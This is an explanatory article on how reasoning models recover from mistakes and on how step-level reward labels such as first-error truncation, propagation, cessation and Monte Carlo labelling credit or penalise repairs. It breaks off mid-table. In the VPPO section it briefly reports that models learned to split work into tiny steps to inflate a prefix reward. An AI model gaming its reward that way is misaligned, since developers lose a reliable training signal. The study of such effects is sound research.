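# Recovery after a mistake in reasoning models: how it is trained and how it is measured

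## Reasoning traces, rewards and the meaning of recovery

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, here called the reasoning trace, can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of words. Long traces often contain mistakes, such as a multiplication error, a misread condition or a forgotten case, so developers want models that can recover. Recovery means noticing a mistake, fixing it, and continuing from the corrected step to a correct result. Developers also need to distinguish recovery from text that only looks like it, since a model can write "wait, let me check that" when there is nothing to fix.

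### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but it generates both in this way.

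A reasoning model cannot delete what it has already written in its trace. If it wrongly writes 17 × 24 = 398, the 398 stays in the input for every later token, even if the model then corrects it. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took traces that had ended in wrong answers, removed the branches the model had abandoned, and found that accuracy rose substantially. They concluded that models do not fully "unsee" a mistake when they backtrack.

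Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the same effect differently in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns, then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every answer in the history was wrong. This result is encouraging but limited, because a mistake in the middle of the current trace is harder to ignore than one in an earlier answer. The history contained earlier answers without the reasoning behind them, and the new traces did not refer back to those answers, so each turn was close to a fresh start.

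Some systems can erase failed reasoning. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model can issue a backtrack command. The surrounding software then cuts the text back to the chosen step and inserts a short note on why the branch failed. Ordinary reasoning models have no such mechanism, so the mistake stays in their context as they continue.

### How training shapes a trace

A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Two further kinds of training then shape how it reasons.

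In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model problems with example responses and adjust its parameters to make each token of the response more probable, given the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows in a derivation that every token counts equally, whatever its quality. The model therefore learns little beyond what the examples contain. DeepSeek-AI remarked that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, which a model would need in order to learn what to write after an error.

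In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI gave 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, with a separate reward for using the tags. Its algorithm sampled 16 responses to each question, subtracted the group's average reward from each response's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and ignoring the tag reward, each right response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same weight, so when a response contains a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake as much as the correction.

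A process reward model gives finer feedback because it is a second model trained to score each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained one on 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Labellers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers used the model to pick the best of many finished solutions and did not change the model that wrote them, but developers can also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

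### The four acts of recovery

Recovery involves noticing that something is wrong, locating the faulty step, repairing it, and continuing from the repair. These verbs describe what happens in the text, without implying that the model is aware of anything. For example, a model might be asked how much a theatre can still earn if it has 17 rows of 24 seats, 58 seats are taken, and each remaining seat sells for 3 euros. Its trace might run as follows.

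1. 17 × 24 = 398 seats.
2. 398 − 58 = 340 seats left.
3. 340 × 3 = 1,020 euros.
4. Working backwards: 1,020 ÷ 3 = 340 and 340 + 58 = 398, but 398 ÷ 24 is not 17. Something is wrong.
5. The subtraction and the last multiplication are fine, so the fault is in line 1.
6. 17 × 24 = 408.
7. 408 − 58 = 350, and 350 × 3 = 1,050 euros.

The mistake is in line 1, and lines 4 to 7 each perform one act. Any of these acts can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

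| Act | Line | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | The trace has no check and ends with 1,020 |
| Locate | 5 | The trace blames the subtraction, redoes it and gets 340 again |
| Repair | 6 | The trace returns to line 1 and now computes 418 |
| Continue | 7 | The trace writes 408, then multiplies the old 340 by 3 and answers 1,020 |

Noticing a mistake doesn't always reveal where it began, because the steps that follow it can look sound. In lines 2 and 3, the arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number, and the contradiction appears only in line 4. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats this gap between where an error starts and where it shows as the main difficulty in finding the first wrong step.

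Experiments can separate finding a mistake from fixing it by doing one of the two for the model. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked five models to identify the first wrong step in traces from simple tasks such as sorting words. The best, GPT-4, was right 53% of the time. When told where the error was, models could mostly correct the solution, which suggested that finding errors was harder for them than fixing them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a similar gap in later models, which solve word problems well but struggle to find the first error in a student's solution.

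More recent evidence makes fixing mistakes look harder. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, restarting them from the middle of runs that had already gone wrong. The three strongest models tested (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3) together rescued 18% of these runs unaided, 24% when told that an error existed, and 37% when told where the error was and what type it was. Adding the location and type helped most, but more than half of the runs still failed, which shows that a correct diagnosis may not be enough for recovery. These figures do not transfer directly to mathematics, because undoing changes to saved files is a bigger job than recomputing a product.

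A right final answer does not prove that any of the four acts took place. If line 2 had contained a second slip, 398 − 58 = 350, the trace would have reached the right answer, 1,050, without any repair. Of the 300 logical deduction traces that Tyen and colleagues collected, 45 had right answers but only 6 were free of logical mistakes, so at least 39 of the right answers came from flawed reasoning.

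### Backtracking, rechecking and restarting

Three other behaviours can look like recovery in a reasoning trace. One is backtracking, which means dropping a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point, whether or not that line was wrong. A solver may, for example, abandon a valid method because it is slow. Feng and colleagues drew each trace as a graph and marked the abandoned branches as failed, but they cautioned that this label did not indicate whether the steps were correct. A trace with no failed branches could still reach a wrong answer.

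If line 1 had read 408, line 4 would have been rechecking, because the backward calculation would have returned 17 rows and left nothing to repair. Rechecking a correct answer can be prudent, but it can also go on too long. *ARBOR* (2026) reviews the usual measures of two kinds of waste: the number of rounds of solving after the first correct answer, and the share of the text that comes after the model has abandoned a correct step.

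Restarting means solving the problem again from the original question. A restart may reach 1,050 without the trace ever identifying line 1 as the source of the error. It also redoes every correct step and can repeat the mistake. The old mistake remains in the model's input if the model starts over within the same trace, but not if a user or program requests a new attempt in an empty context.

While DeepSeek-AI was training R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the traces. The word can introduce a repair, a change of method, a needless check or a fresh start, so its frequency is a poor measure of how often the model recovered from mistakes.

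### A two-state model of why recovery matters

A well-known objection to language models, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun has raised, is that their errors compound. Miranda (2026) formalizes this argument in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. If each step independently goes wrong with probability e, and no error is ever corrected, the chance that T steps are all correct is (1 − e)^T. With a 1% chance of error per step, this falls below one half after 69 steps and to about 13% after 200.

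Now let a derailed solution come back. At any moment the solution is either on track or off track. An on-track solution derails with probability e at the next step, and an off-track one is put right with probability r. If xₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)xₜ + r(1 − xₜ).

Setting xₜ₊₁ equal to xₜ gives the long-run share of time on track, r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.20, this is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The distance from that level is multiplied by 0.79 at each step, so the share settles there well before the end of a 200-step solution.

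| Chance per step of being put right | On track at step 200 | Long-run share on track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 |
| 1% | 51% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

The error rate is 1% in every row, so the share of solutions that never go wrong is always 13%. In the last row, a further 82% have gone wrong at least once but are back on track at step 200. To reach 95% without any recovery, a model would need an error rate of about 0.024% per step, about one-fortieth of the rate here. Even a modest ability to recover helps more than a large cut in the error rate. Halving the error rate with no recovery raises the share on track at step 200 to only 37%, while keeping it at 1% and adding a 5% chance of repair raises that share to 83%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) compares this with communication, computer memory and quantum computing, where error correction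 also allows systems to grow.

The same mathematics has had some testing on revised answers, rather than on the steps of a trace. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question again over five rounds, showing them only their previous answer. They measured how often a right answer stayed right after a round (CL) and how often a wrong one became right (CS), and derived a long-run accuracy of CS/(1 − CL + CS). With CL at 0.99 and CS at 0.20, this gives the 95% above. The predicted accuracy curves closely matched the measured ones across eight models and eight datasets. The theory does not cover long reasoning traces.

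The model's assumptions may not hold for traces. It assumes that both rates are constant and that each step depends only on whether the solution is currently on track. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which also models reasoning as a chain of states, acknowledges that a language model conditions on its whole context and that a simple chain cannot represent this. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, for example, errors in the history made further errors more likely in models that did not reason before answering. The chance of repair may also fall the longer a mistake goes uncorrected. Among the desktop agents, Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 29% of its failed runs when it took over right after the mistake and 19% when it took over fifteen steps later.

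The model also treats every error as repairable. Suppose instead that one mistake in ten is permanent, such as a misreading of the question that no later check would expose. The share on track at step 200 is then about 79% instead of 95%, and it falls to about 37% by step 1,000 and continues towards zero. It is hard to estimate how common permanent mistakes are from failed traces alone. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that early errors typically carried through to the end in a sample of incorrect traces. But traces that repair an early error usually end in a right answer, so that sample would have excluded most of them.

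## What feedback that stops at the first error leaves out

A model's chance of repairing a mistake depends partly on the feedback it received in training for text written after mistakes. In much of the research on step-by-step feedback, models received no such feedback. Lightman and colleagues' step labels, the best-known example, end at the first wrong step. Several later tests and training methods also rely on the position of the first error.

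### How OpenAI's labellers marked a solution

Each labeller saw a mathematics problem, its correct final answer and a solution that a version of GPT-4 had written one step per line. The labeller marked the steps in order as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. Any other step was negative, and the task ended at the first negative step.

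In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several candidates for the next step, and the solution then continued from one they had approved. If they rated all the candidates negative, they could write a step themselves. Nobody in either phase labelled a step that came after an error. The researchers also selected wrong solutions that looked convincing, so only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, and most of the others contained an error at which labelling would stop.

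Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first error. The first was that it simplified their comparison of process supervision, which labels steps, with outcome supervision, which labels only the result. When a solution is right, both kinds of label indicate that every step is correct. When it is wrong, both reveal that a mistake exists, and the step labels also show where it is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret. The second reason was that marking the first error takes little extra work. When a problem has no easily checked answer, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right, and then only needs to record its position.

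Both reasons suit a study of reward models, but neither concerns recovery. The same labels cause problems when other researchers use them to judge or train a model whose traces contain corrections. The problem already appears in the original scoring rule, which multiplied the reward model's estimates of the probability that each step was correct. Suppose that such a model gave line 1 of the theatre trace, where 17 × 24 became 398, a score of 0.05 and each of the other six lines 0.95. The product would be about 0.037. A trace that stopped after line 3 with the wrong answer, 1,020 euros, would score about 0.045. The repaired solution would rank lower because it is longer. Using the lowest step score instead of the product, which worked almost as well in the study, would only give the two solutions the same score.

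This omission matters little when the reward model can choose among hundreds of solutions and some have no errors, but it matters more on hard problems, where every candidate may contain one.

The labels do leave room for backtracking. In one solution that Lightman and colleagues printed, the model was looking for an odd number, tried 4, noted that 4 is not odd and went on to find 17. The reward model accepted the solution. Trying a candidate and rejecting it is a legitimate method, so there was no mistake to mark.

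### Truncation and propagation

Once annotators have marked the first error, developers can either leave the later steps unlabelled (truncation) or count them all as wrong (propagation). The two are easy to confuse because a dataset that records only the position of the first error supports both. For example, in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison model on OpenAI's data by labelling the steps before the first error correct and all the others incorrect, so steps that OpenAI's labellers had left blank became negative examples.

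The theatre trace, which reaches the right answer after a repair, shows how much the choice matters. The last column gives the effect of an outcome reward.

| Lines | What they do | Truncation | Propagation | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes the mistake | Wrong | Wrong | Rewarded |
| 2–3 | Calculate correctly from the wrong number | No label | Wrong | Rewarded |
| 4–5 | Notice and locate the mistake | No label | Wrong | Rewarded |
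| 6–7 | Repair it and continue | No label | Wrong | Rewarded |

Suppose a developer turned the step labels into rewards, with +1 for a correct step, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a step without a label. Under truncation, the full trace and the trace that stops at 1,020 would both total −1, so the reward would not favor the repair. Under propagation, the full trace would total −7 and the shorter one −3, so the repair would lower the total by four points. Averaging over the labelled steps would remove this penalty for length, but the two traces would then tie. Propagation would also discourage the repair more directly, because any training method that makes wrong-labelled steps less probable would make lines 4 to 7 less probable, and those are the lines developers want.

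The conventions also produce different reward models. A model trained on truncated labels gets no training on steps that follow a mistake. It might score line 6 highly because 17 × 24 is 408, or poorly because line 6 contradicts line 1, and nothing in the labels determines which. A model trained on propagated labels learns to reject every step after an error.

### Whether a step can be correct after an error

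Jia and colleagues make a serious argument for propagation. They hold that once an error occurs, later steps inherit it, so whether each of them is correct is no longer well defined. In line 2 of the theatre trace, for example, the subtraction 398 − 58 = 340 is right, but the theatre does not have 340 seats left. One annotator could reasonably accept the line and another reject it.

Their solution is to label prefixes, meaning the trace from its beginning up to a given step. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain a logical error and 0 if they do not. It follows that

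y(t + 1) ≥ y(t),

because adding a step cannot remove an error from the text before it. The label of the complete trace is the largest of its prefix labels, so a single error makes the whole trace wrong. This is the "weakest link" of the title. In one of their examples, a solution needed distinct whole numbers with a product of 84 and wrongly used 2 twice in its third step. The fourth step added 7, 2, 2 and 3 correctly to get 14. Their reward model gave a 94% probability that the prefix ending there contained an error, which is the right verdict under this definition.

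The argument works for steps that build on an error but is much weaker for steps that reject one. In the theatre trace, line 4 correctly reports a contradiction and line 6 correctly states that 17 × 24 = 408, and neither line is unclear. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a later step may correct an earlier mistake and so break the strict rule.

As a remedy, they also suggest representing the reasoning as a graph of the conclusions currently in force, with an arrow from each conclusion to those derived from it. Conclusions withdrawn later in the trace are removed from the graph. In the theatre example, line 1 adds the false value 398, and lines 2 and 3 derive 340 and 1,020 from it. The repair replaces these values with 408, 350 and 1,050. The graph then contains no errors, so a fall in the estimated error probability would identify a useful correction. The proposal remains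 conceptual because they trained their reward model on traces without self-correction.

Recovered traces would also be a problem for their main method, which learns to find wrong steps from final answers alone. It treats a right answer as evidence that no prefix contains an error, so a trace that makes a mistake and repairs it would train the reward model to accept the mistake. A related test suggests that the method tolerates some of this. The researchers replaced 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labelled "correct", and the average score on ProcessBench, a benchmark on which people have marked the first error in each solution, fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the main comparison, which used different training data, the method scored 40.2 against 38.1 for the best rival. These are good results for finding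 first errors, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well a method judges the steps that follow.

### The argument from imitation learning

The case for giving feedback after an error is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's decisions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the program's errors can compound, because its own actions determine which situations it faces next.

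Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. One mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where its training gives no guidance and further mistakes become likely. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can then reach the order of T²ε, compared with about Tε if mistakes had no effect on later situations. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, T²ε is 10 mistakes and Tε is 0.1.

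Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that is close to how language models learn. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence while always seeing the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own predictions instead, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same values of ε and T. This matches the two-state model described earlier when the chance of repair equals the chance of error, so a program that has gone wrong stays wrong until a second error happens to correct it.

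Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner retrains on the original data plus these new examples, and the cycle repeats.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A learner trained only on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a learner trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against one, a position no demonstration had covered. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read a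 word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue, and accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. An error there changed only a small part of the next input, whereas in a reasoning trace a wrong number can affect everything that depends on it.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far. Fine-tuning on flawless solutions resembles training on the expert's laps, because the data contains no examples of what to write after the model's own mistakes. First-error labels improve on this by covering solutions that the model wrote itself. But the labelling stops at the first error, which is where DAgger would start to add new information. DAgger's expert also supplies the right action, while a step label only rates the action taken.

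Feedback after an error is also limited, because demonstrations of recovery help only with mistakes that someone knows how to repair. Ross and colleagues proved that the learner's mistakes add at most uTε to the total loss, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover either, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

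### What a model can still learn about recovery

A model learns almost nothing about recovery directly from step labels that stop at the first error. The labels still have some indirect value, and the model also learns from other sources.

First-error labels train a reward model to notice and locate mistakes, which are two of the four acts of recovery. A program could use such a model to stop a trace and point to the faulty step. This makes a repair more likely but far from certain, as the desktop agents showed. Developers can also use the labels to train the model that writes the solutions, which can make errors rarer, but in the two-state model, rarer errors helped less than a modest chance of repair.

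The reward for the final answer is a more direct source of recovery. It reinforces every step in a trace that ends correctly, including repairs, so a model can learn to recover even if no one has labelled a corrective step. A model may also have some ability to recover before it receives any step labels, because pretraining text includes people correcting themselves in forum threads and discussions of code. Truncation doesn't affect that ability, but propagation could weaken it if developers use the labels as rewards, because corrections would then count as wrong steps.

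What a model learns about recovery therefore depends on how developers combine the signals. Two methods from 2026 deliberately use the first error but combine it with other training in different ways.

### Rewarding the steps before the error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Save the Good Prefix* that outcome reward wastes the correct steps in failed solutions. Of the 3,000 wrong solutions they examined, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They then had the model continue from the correct openings of failed attempts at 30 competition problems. On eight of the problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This suggests that the correct openings helped, but the comparison is uneven because the model made 32 continuations from each opening, so a problem could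 receive up to 1,024 further attempts.

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) uses a process reward model only to find the first error in a wrong solution. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the error. Correct solutions keep their full reward of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average.

If 4 of 16 equal-length solutions are right and the rewarded opening makes up a third of each wrong one, the group average is 0.375. Subtracting that average gives tokens in right solutions a weight of +0.625, tokens in the rewarded openings +0.125, and the remaining tokens −0.375. With outcome reward alone, the average would be 0.25, so every token in a wrong solution would get −0.25. VPPO also provides a signal when all 16 solutions are wrong, while outcome reward provides none.

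The method raised average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested. The second column below shows results for GRPO, the group-based algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for R1. The third shows results from adding the average score from a process reward model to the outcome reward.

| Model | Outcome reward only | Average step score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
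| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The gains over outcome reward are modest but consistent, while adding raw step scores made every model worse. This supports the view that the position of the first error is a more reliable signal than a score for each step. In an early version, models still learned to exploit this signal by splitting their work into many tiny steps, which moved more text into the rewarded opening. Liu and colleagues reduced this by leaving the end of each opening unrewarded.

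Under VPPO, if a trace recovers from an error and reaches the right answer, all its tokens keep the full reward. But suppose a model repairs its first mistake and then makes a second one that spoils the answer. The repair comes after the first error, so it gets −0.375 in the example above, a heavier penalty than the −0.25 from outcome reward. The accuracy gains could come from fewer first errors, more successful repairs or both. The models also wrote numbered steps with any special reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not carry over to long traces with frequent rechecking.

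### Replacing the first wrong step

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CausalOPD*, go further and train the model on what it should have written instead of the error. They taught a small model, Qwen3-8B, to diagnose faults in ventilation equipment, identify respiratory illnesses and analyse insider-trading cases. Each answer had to move from evidence through a mechanism to a conclusion.

The small model first learns from examples written by a larger teacher model. It then writes its own answers. The teacher, which also has the correct conclusion, checks each step against a set of rules for the field and marks it as verified, violated or unresolved. The method uses an answer only if every step before the first violation is verified. It keeps those steps, replaces the wrong step with a short description of the broken rule, and resumes training from there. The small model learns from repaired continuations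 and then practises writing its own through reinforcement learning. Each round replaces the old answers with new ones, so training follows the model's current mistakes, much as DAgger does.

The main measure was path correctness, the share of answers in which every step was valid. The method averaged 83.2% across the three fields, compared with 59.7% for training on whole answers corrected by the teacher and 64.4% for reinforcement learning with the same reward terms over complete answers. Of the answers with a correct conclusion, 4.4% contained an invalid step, compared with 15.7% for training on corrected answers. Further experiments suggest that the position of the error was an important cause of the improvement. Restarting from a random step achieved only 41% of the gain from locating the first error, and reusing the first round's answers instead of collecting new ones lowered path correctness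 by 9 points.

This is strong evidence that the first error is a good place to direct training, at least in fields where experts can write down the rules, but it is weaker evidence about recovery. During training, the method deletes the small model's wrong step, so the model never has to continue with that step in view. In use, nothing deletes the step or identifies the broken rule. The training therefore mainly teaches the model to write the right step the first time. It would transfer more naturally to a system such as the one in *Search, Fail, Recover*, which cuts failed reasoning from the text. The measure of success also favors getting each step right the first time, since an answer that contained a wrong step and then corrected it would still fail the test of path correctness.

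## Labelling the steps that follow a mistake

To learn to credit repairs, a process reward model needs training labels that distinguish repairs from further errors in the steps after a mistake. Developers have often aimed for different behaviour. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), for example, lists as a strength that its reward model's score drops at the first error and stays low afterwards, a pattern that prevents the model from crediting a repair.

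### How reward models judge repaired solutions

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested whether existing reward models could judge solutions that contain corrected mistakes. They built two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. The solutions in one set had no mistakes, while those in the other had mistakes that were later corrected. The table shows how often three public reward models judged the solutions to be right.

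| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

All three did worse on repaired solutions, two of them much worse. A program that used these models to choose among candidate solutions would discard many correct answers. This result is largely consistent with the reward models' training, since their developers had trained them to flag wrong steps, and the repaired solutions did contain some. The Qwen model's 88% may also be partly due to a tendency to accept steps too readily. In a later test of single steps, it accepted 97% of the correct ones, but more than a third of all the steps it accepted were wrong.

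### Propagation and cessation

Yang and colleagues label the steps after an error using two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. The older propagation convention lacks the second rule.

In one example, the model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5, it divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using this figure, so both are wrong. In step 8, the model says it is rechecking, but it repeats the faulty division and declares the calculations correct, so this step is wrong too. In step 9, it finds the mistake and corrects the ranking. That step and the two after it count as correct. The labels therefore distinguish a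 check that finds the mistake from one that repeats it.

To apply the rules at scale, the researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 re-divided traces to mark its own steps by meaning. They did this because splitting a long trace at blank lines often cuts a thought in half. A reasoning model then judged each step, with the two rules and the reference answer in its prompt. This produced 1.7 million labelled samples, which the researchers used to train a reward model, also with 7 billion parameters.

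They tested it on the steps of 800 solutions. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the steps, and people cross-checked the labels. In the table, precision is the share of accepted steps that were correct, recall is the share of correct steps that the tested model accepted, and F1 combines the two.

| Reward model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' model | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
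| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Trained on OpenAI's step labels | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

The F1 scores understate the improvement. The fourth row implies that at most 62% of the test steps were correct, and at that rate a model that accepted every step would score 0.76. Three of the baselines scored about the same, and the other two rejected most correct steps. However, the test labels follow the same rules as the new model's training labels, while the baselines' developers used other conventions, so some of the gap comes from different definitions.

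When the new model picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the best baseline. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, it tied with the best baseline at 8 correct answers.

A further experiment tested whether the labels after the first error were responsible. With the same solutions cut off at the first error, accuracy on MATH500 was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for the full labels. But when the researchers added more truncated solutions to equalize the number of labels, truncation also reached 79.2%. On AIME, the full labels produced 7 right answers and truncation produced 5, a difference too small to mean much. Labelling the later steps clearly provides more training signal per solution. There is weaker evidence that it teaches something truncated labels cannot,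 although a test that counts only final answers could miss better judgement of individual steps.

### Monte Carlo labelling

Judging every step is expensive, whether people or strong models do it. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cheaper method that needs only the right final answer. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to that answer. A language model called the completer continues the solution from the step several times, and a program checks the results. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

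This works well only if a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Suppose that the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability q. The chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds, so that the wrong step gets a hard label of 1, is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from a mistake (q = 0.2), the chance that at least one recovers is 59% with 4 continuations, 83% with 8 and 97% with 16. Labels therefore get worse when the completer is better at recovery or when there are more continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared their labels with human judgements of 160 steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 continuations, but accuracy fell as the number grew, which they attributed to false positives.

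The opposite labelling error occurs on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, all 8 continuations will fail in 66% of cases, and the step will be labelled 0.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for labelling by using a binary search to find the first error. The program generates several continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the program treats the first half as correct and searches the second half, repeating the process until a single step remains. The search can therefore miss an error in the first half if even one continuation happens to recover from it.

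*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones on ProcessBench and found this kind of delay. On questions the completers usually solved, the Monte Carlo labels tended to place the first error too late. Late placements were concentrated on those questions with the stronger Qwen completer and spread more evenly with a Llama completer. One would expect this pattern if recovery caused the delay.

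Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of future success. They trained one reward model on Monte Carlo labels and another on a language model's judgements of the same 860,000 samples. The first scored 40.1 on ProcessBench and the second scored 46.5. A third model, trained on human labels for fewer than a third as many samples, scored 56.5. When the three models were used to choose among eight answers, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels did best, about one point ahead of the one trained on human labels. A reward model can evidently be useful for predicting success without being good at locating mistakes.

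Soft labels, which estimate future success, have some appeal for recovery because they should fall at a mistake and rise at a repair, and the size of the rise indicates how much the repair helped. But the labels depend on which completer continues the solution. When Yang and colleagues had two completers label 1,000 solutions, the hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. A soft label based on eight continuations is also noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends training on the number of successes out of the number of trials, instead of treating the observed share as exact.

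Yang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the same solutions, which contained about a million steps. The reward model trained on the judge's labels picked a correct answer from eight candidates on MATH500 78.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels. Producing the Monte Carlo labels took about 23,000 GPU hours.

### Discounting successes that came from recovery

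Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, keep Monte Carlo labelling but stop crediting a flawed step when a later step corrects it. A language model checks each continuation that reaches the right answer. If it judges that a later step corrected a flaw in the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. The remaining successes then determine the hard label as before.

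They compared the corrected labels with human ones on OpenAI's test data. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both generator and judge, F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685 and accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%. The correction improved F1 with all seven generators they tried, but about three in ten labels were still wrong with each one.

Training on the cleaner labels raised the reward model's average score on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. The average reached 57.4 after further rounds of training, in which the reward model's own score replaced any label that differed greatly from it. In one solution, the model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. Correcting the labels reduced that score to 42.6, and the extra rounds reduced it to 35.8.

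The gain in choosing answers was smaller. When the reward model chose among eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% with corrected labels and to 75.9% with the extra training. Taking the most common answer gave 75.8%. Since ProcessBench covers only first errors, these results don't show whether the reward model also became better at crediting steps that repair a mistake.

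### A six-step example

A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each, burns 26 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 7. How many bags can she fill? The solution below contains a mistake in step 3 and its correction in step 5. A label of 1 means correct, 0 means wrong and a dash means no label. The Monte Carlo columns use illustrative counts in which 3 of 8 continuations recover from step 3 and 2 of 8 from step 4, always by an explicit correction.

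| Step | Truncation | Propagation | Cessation | Monte Carlo, soft | Monte Carlo, hard | Reflection-aware |
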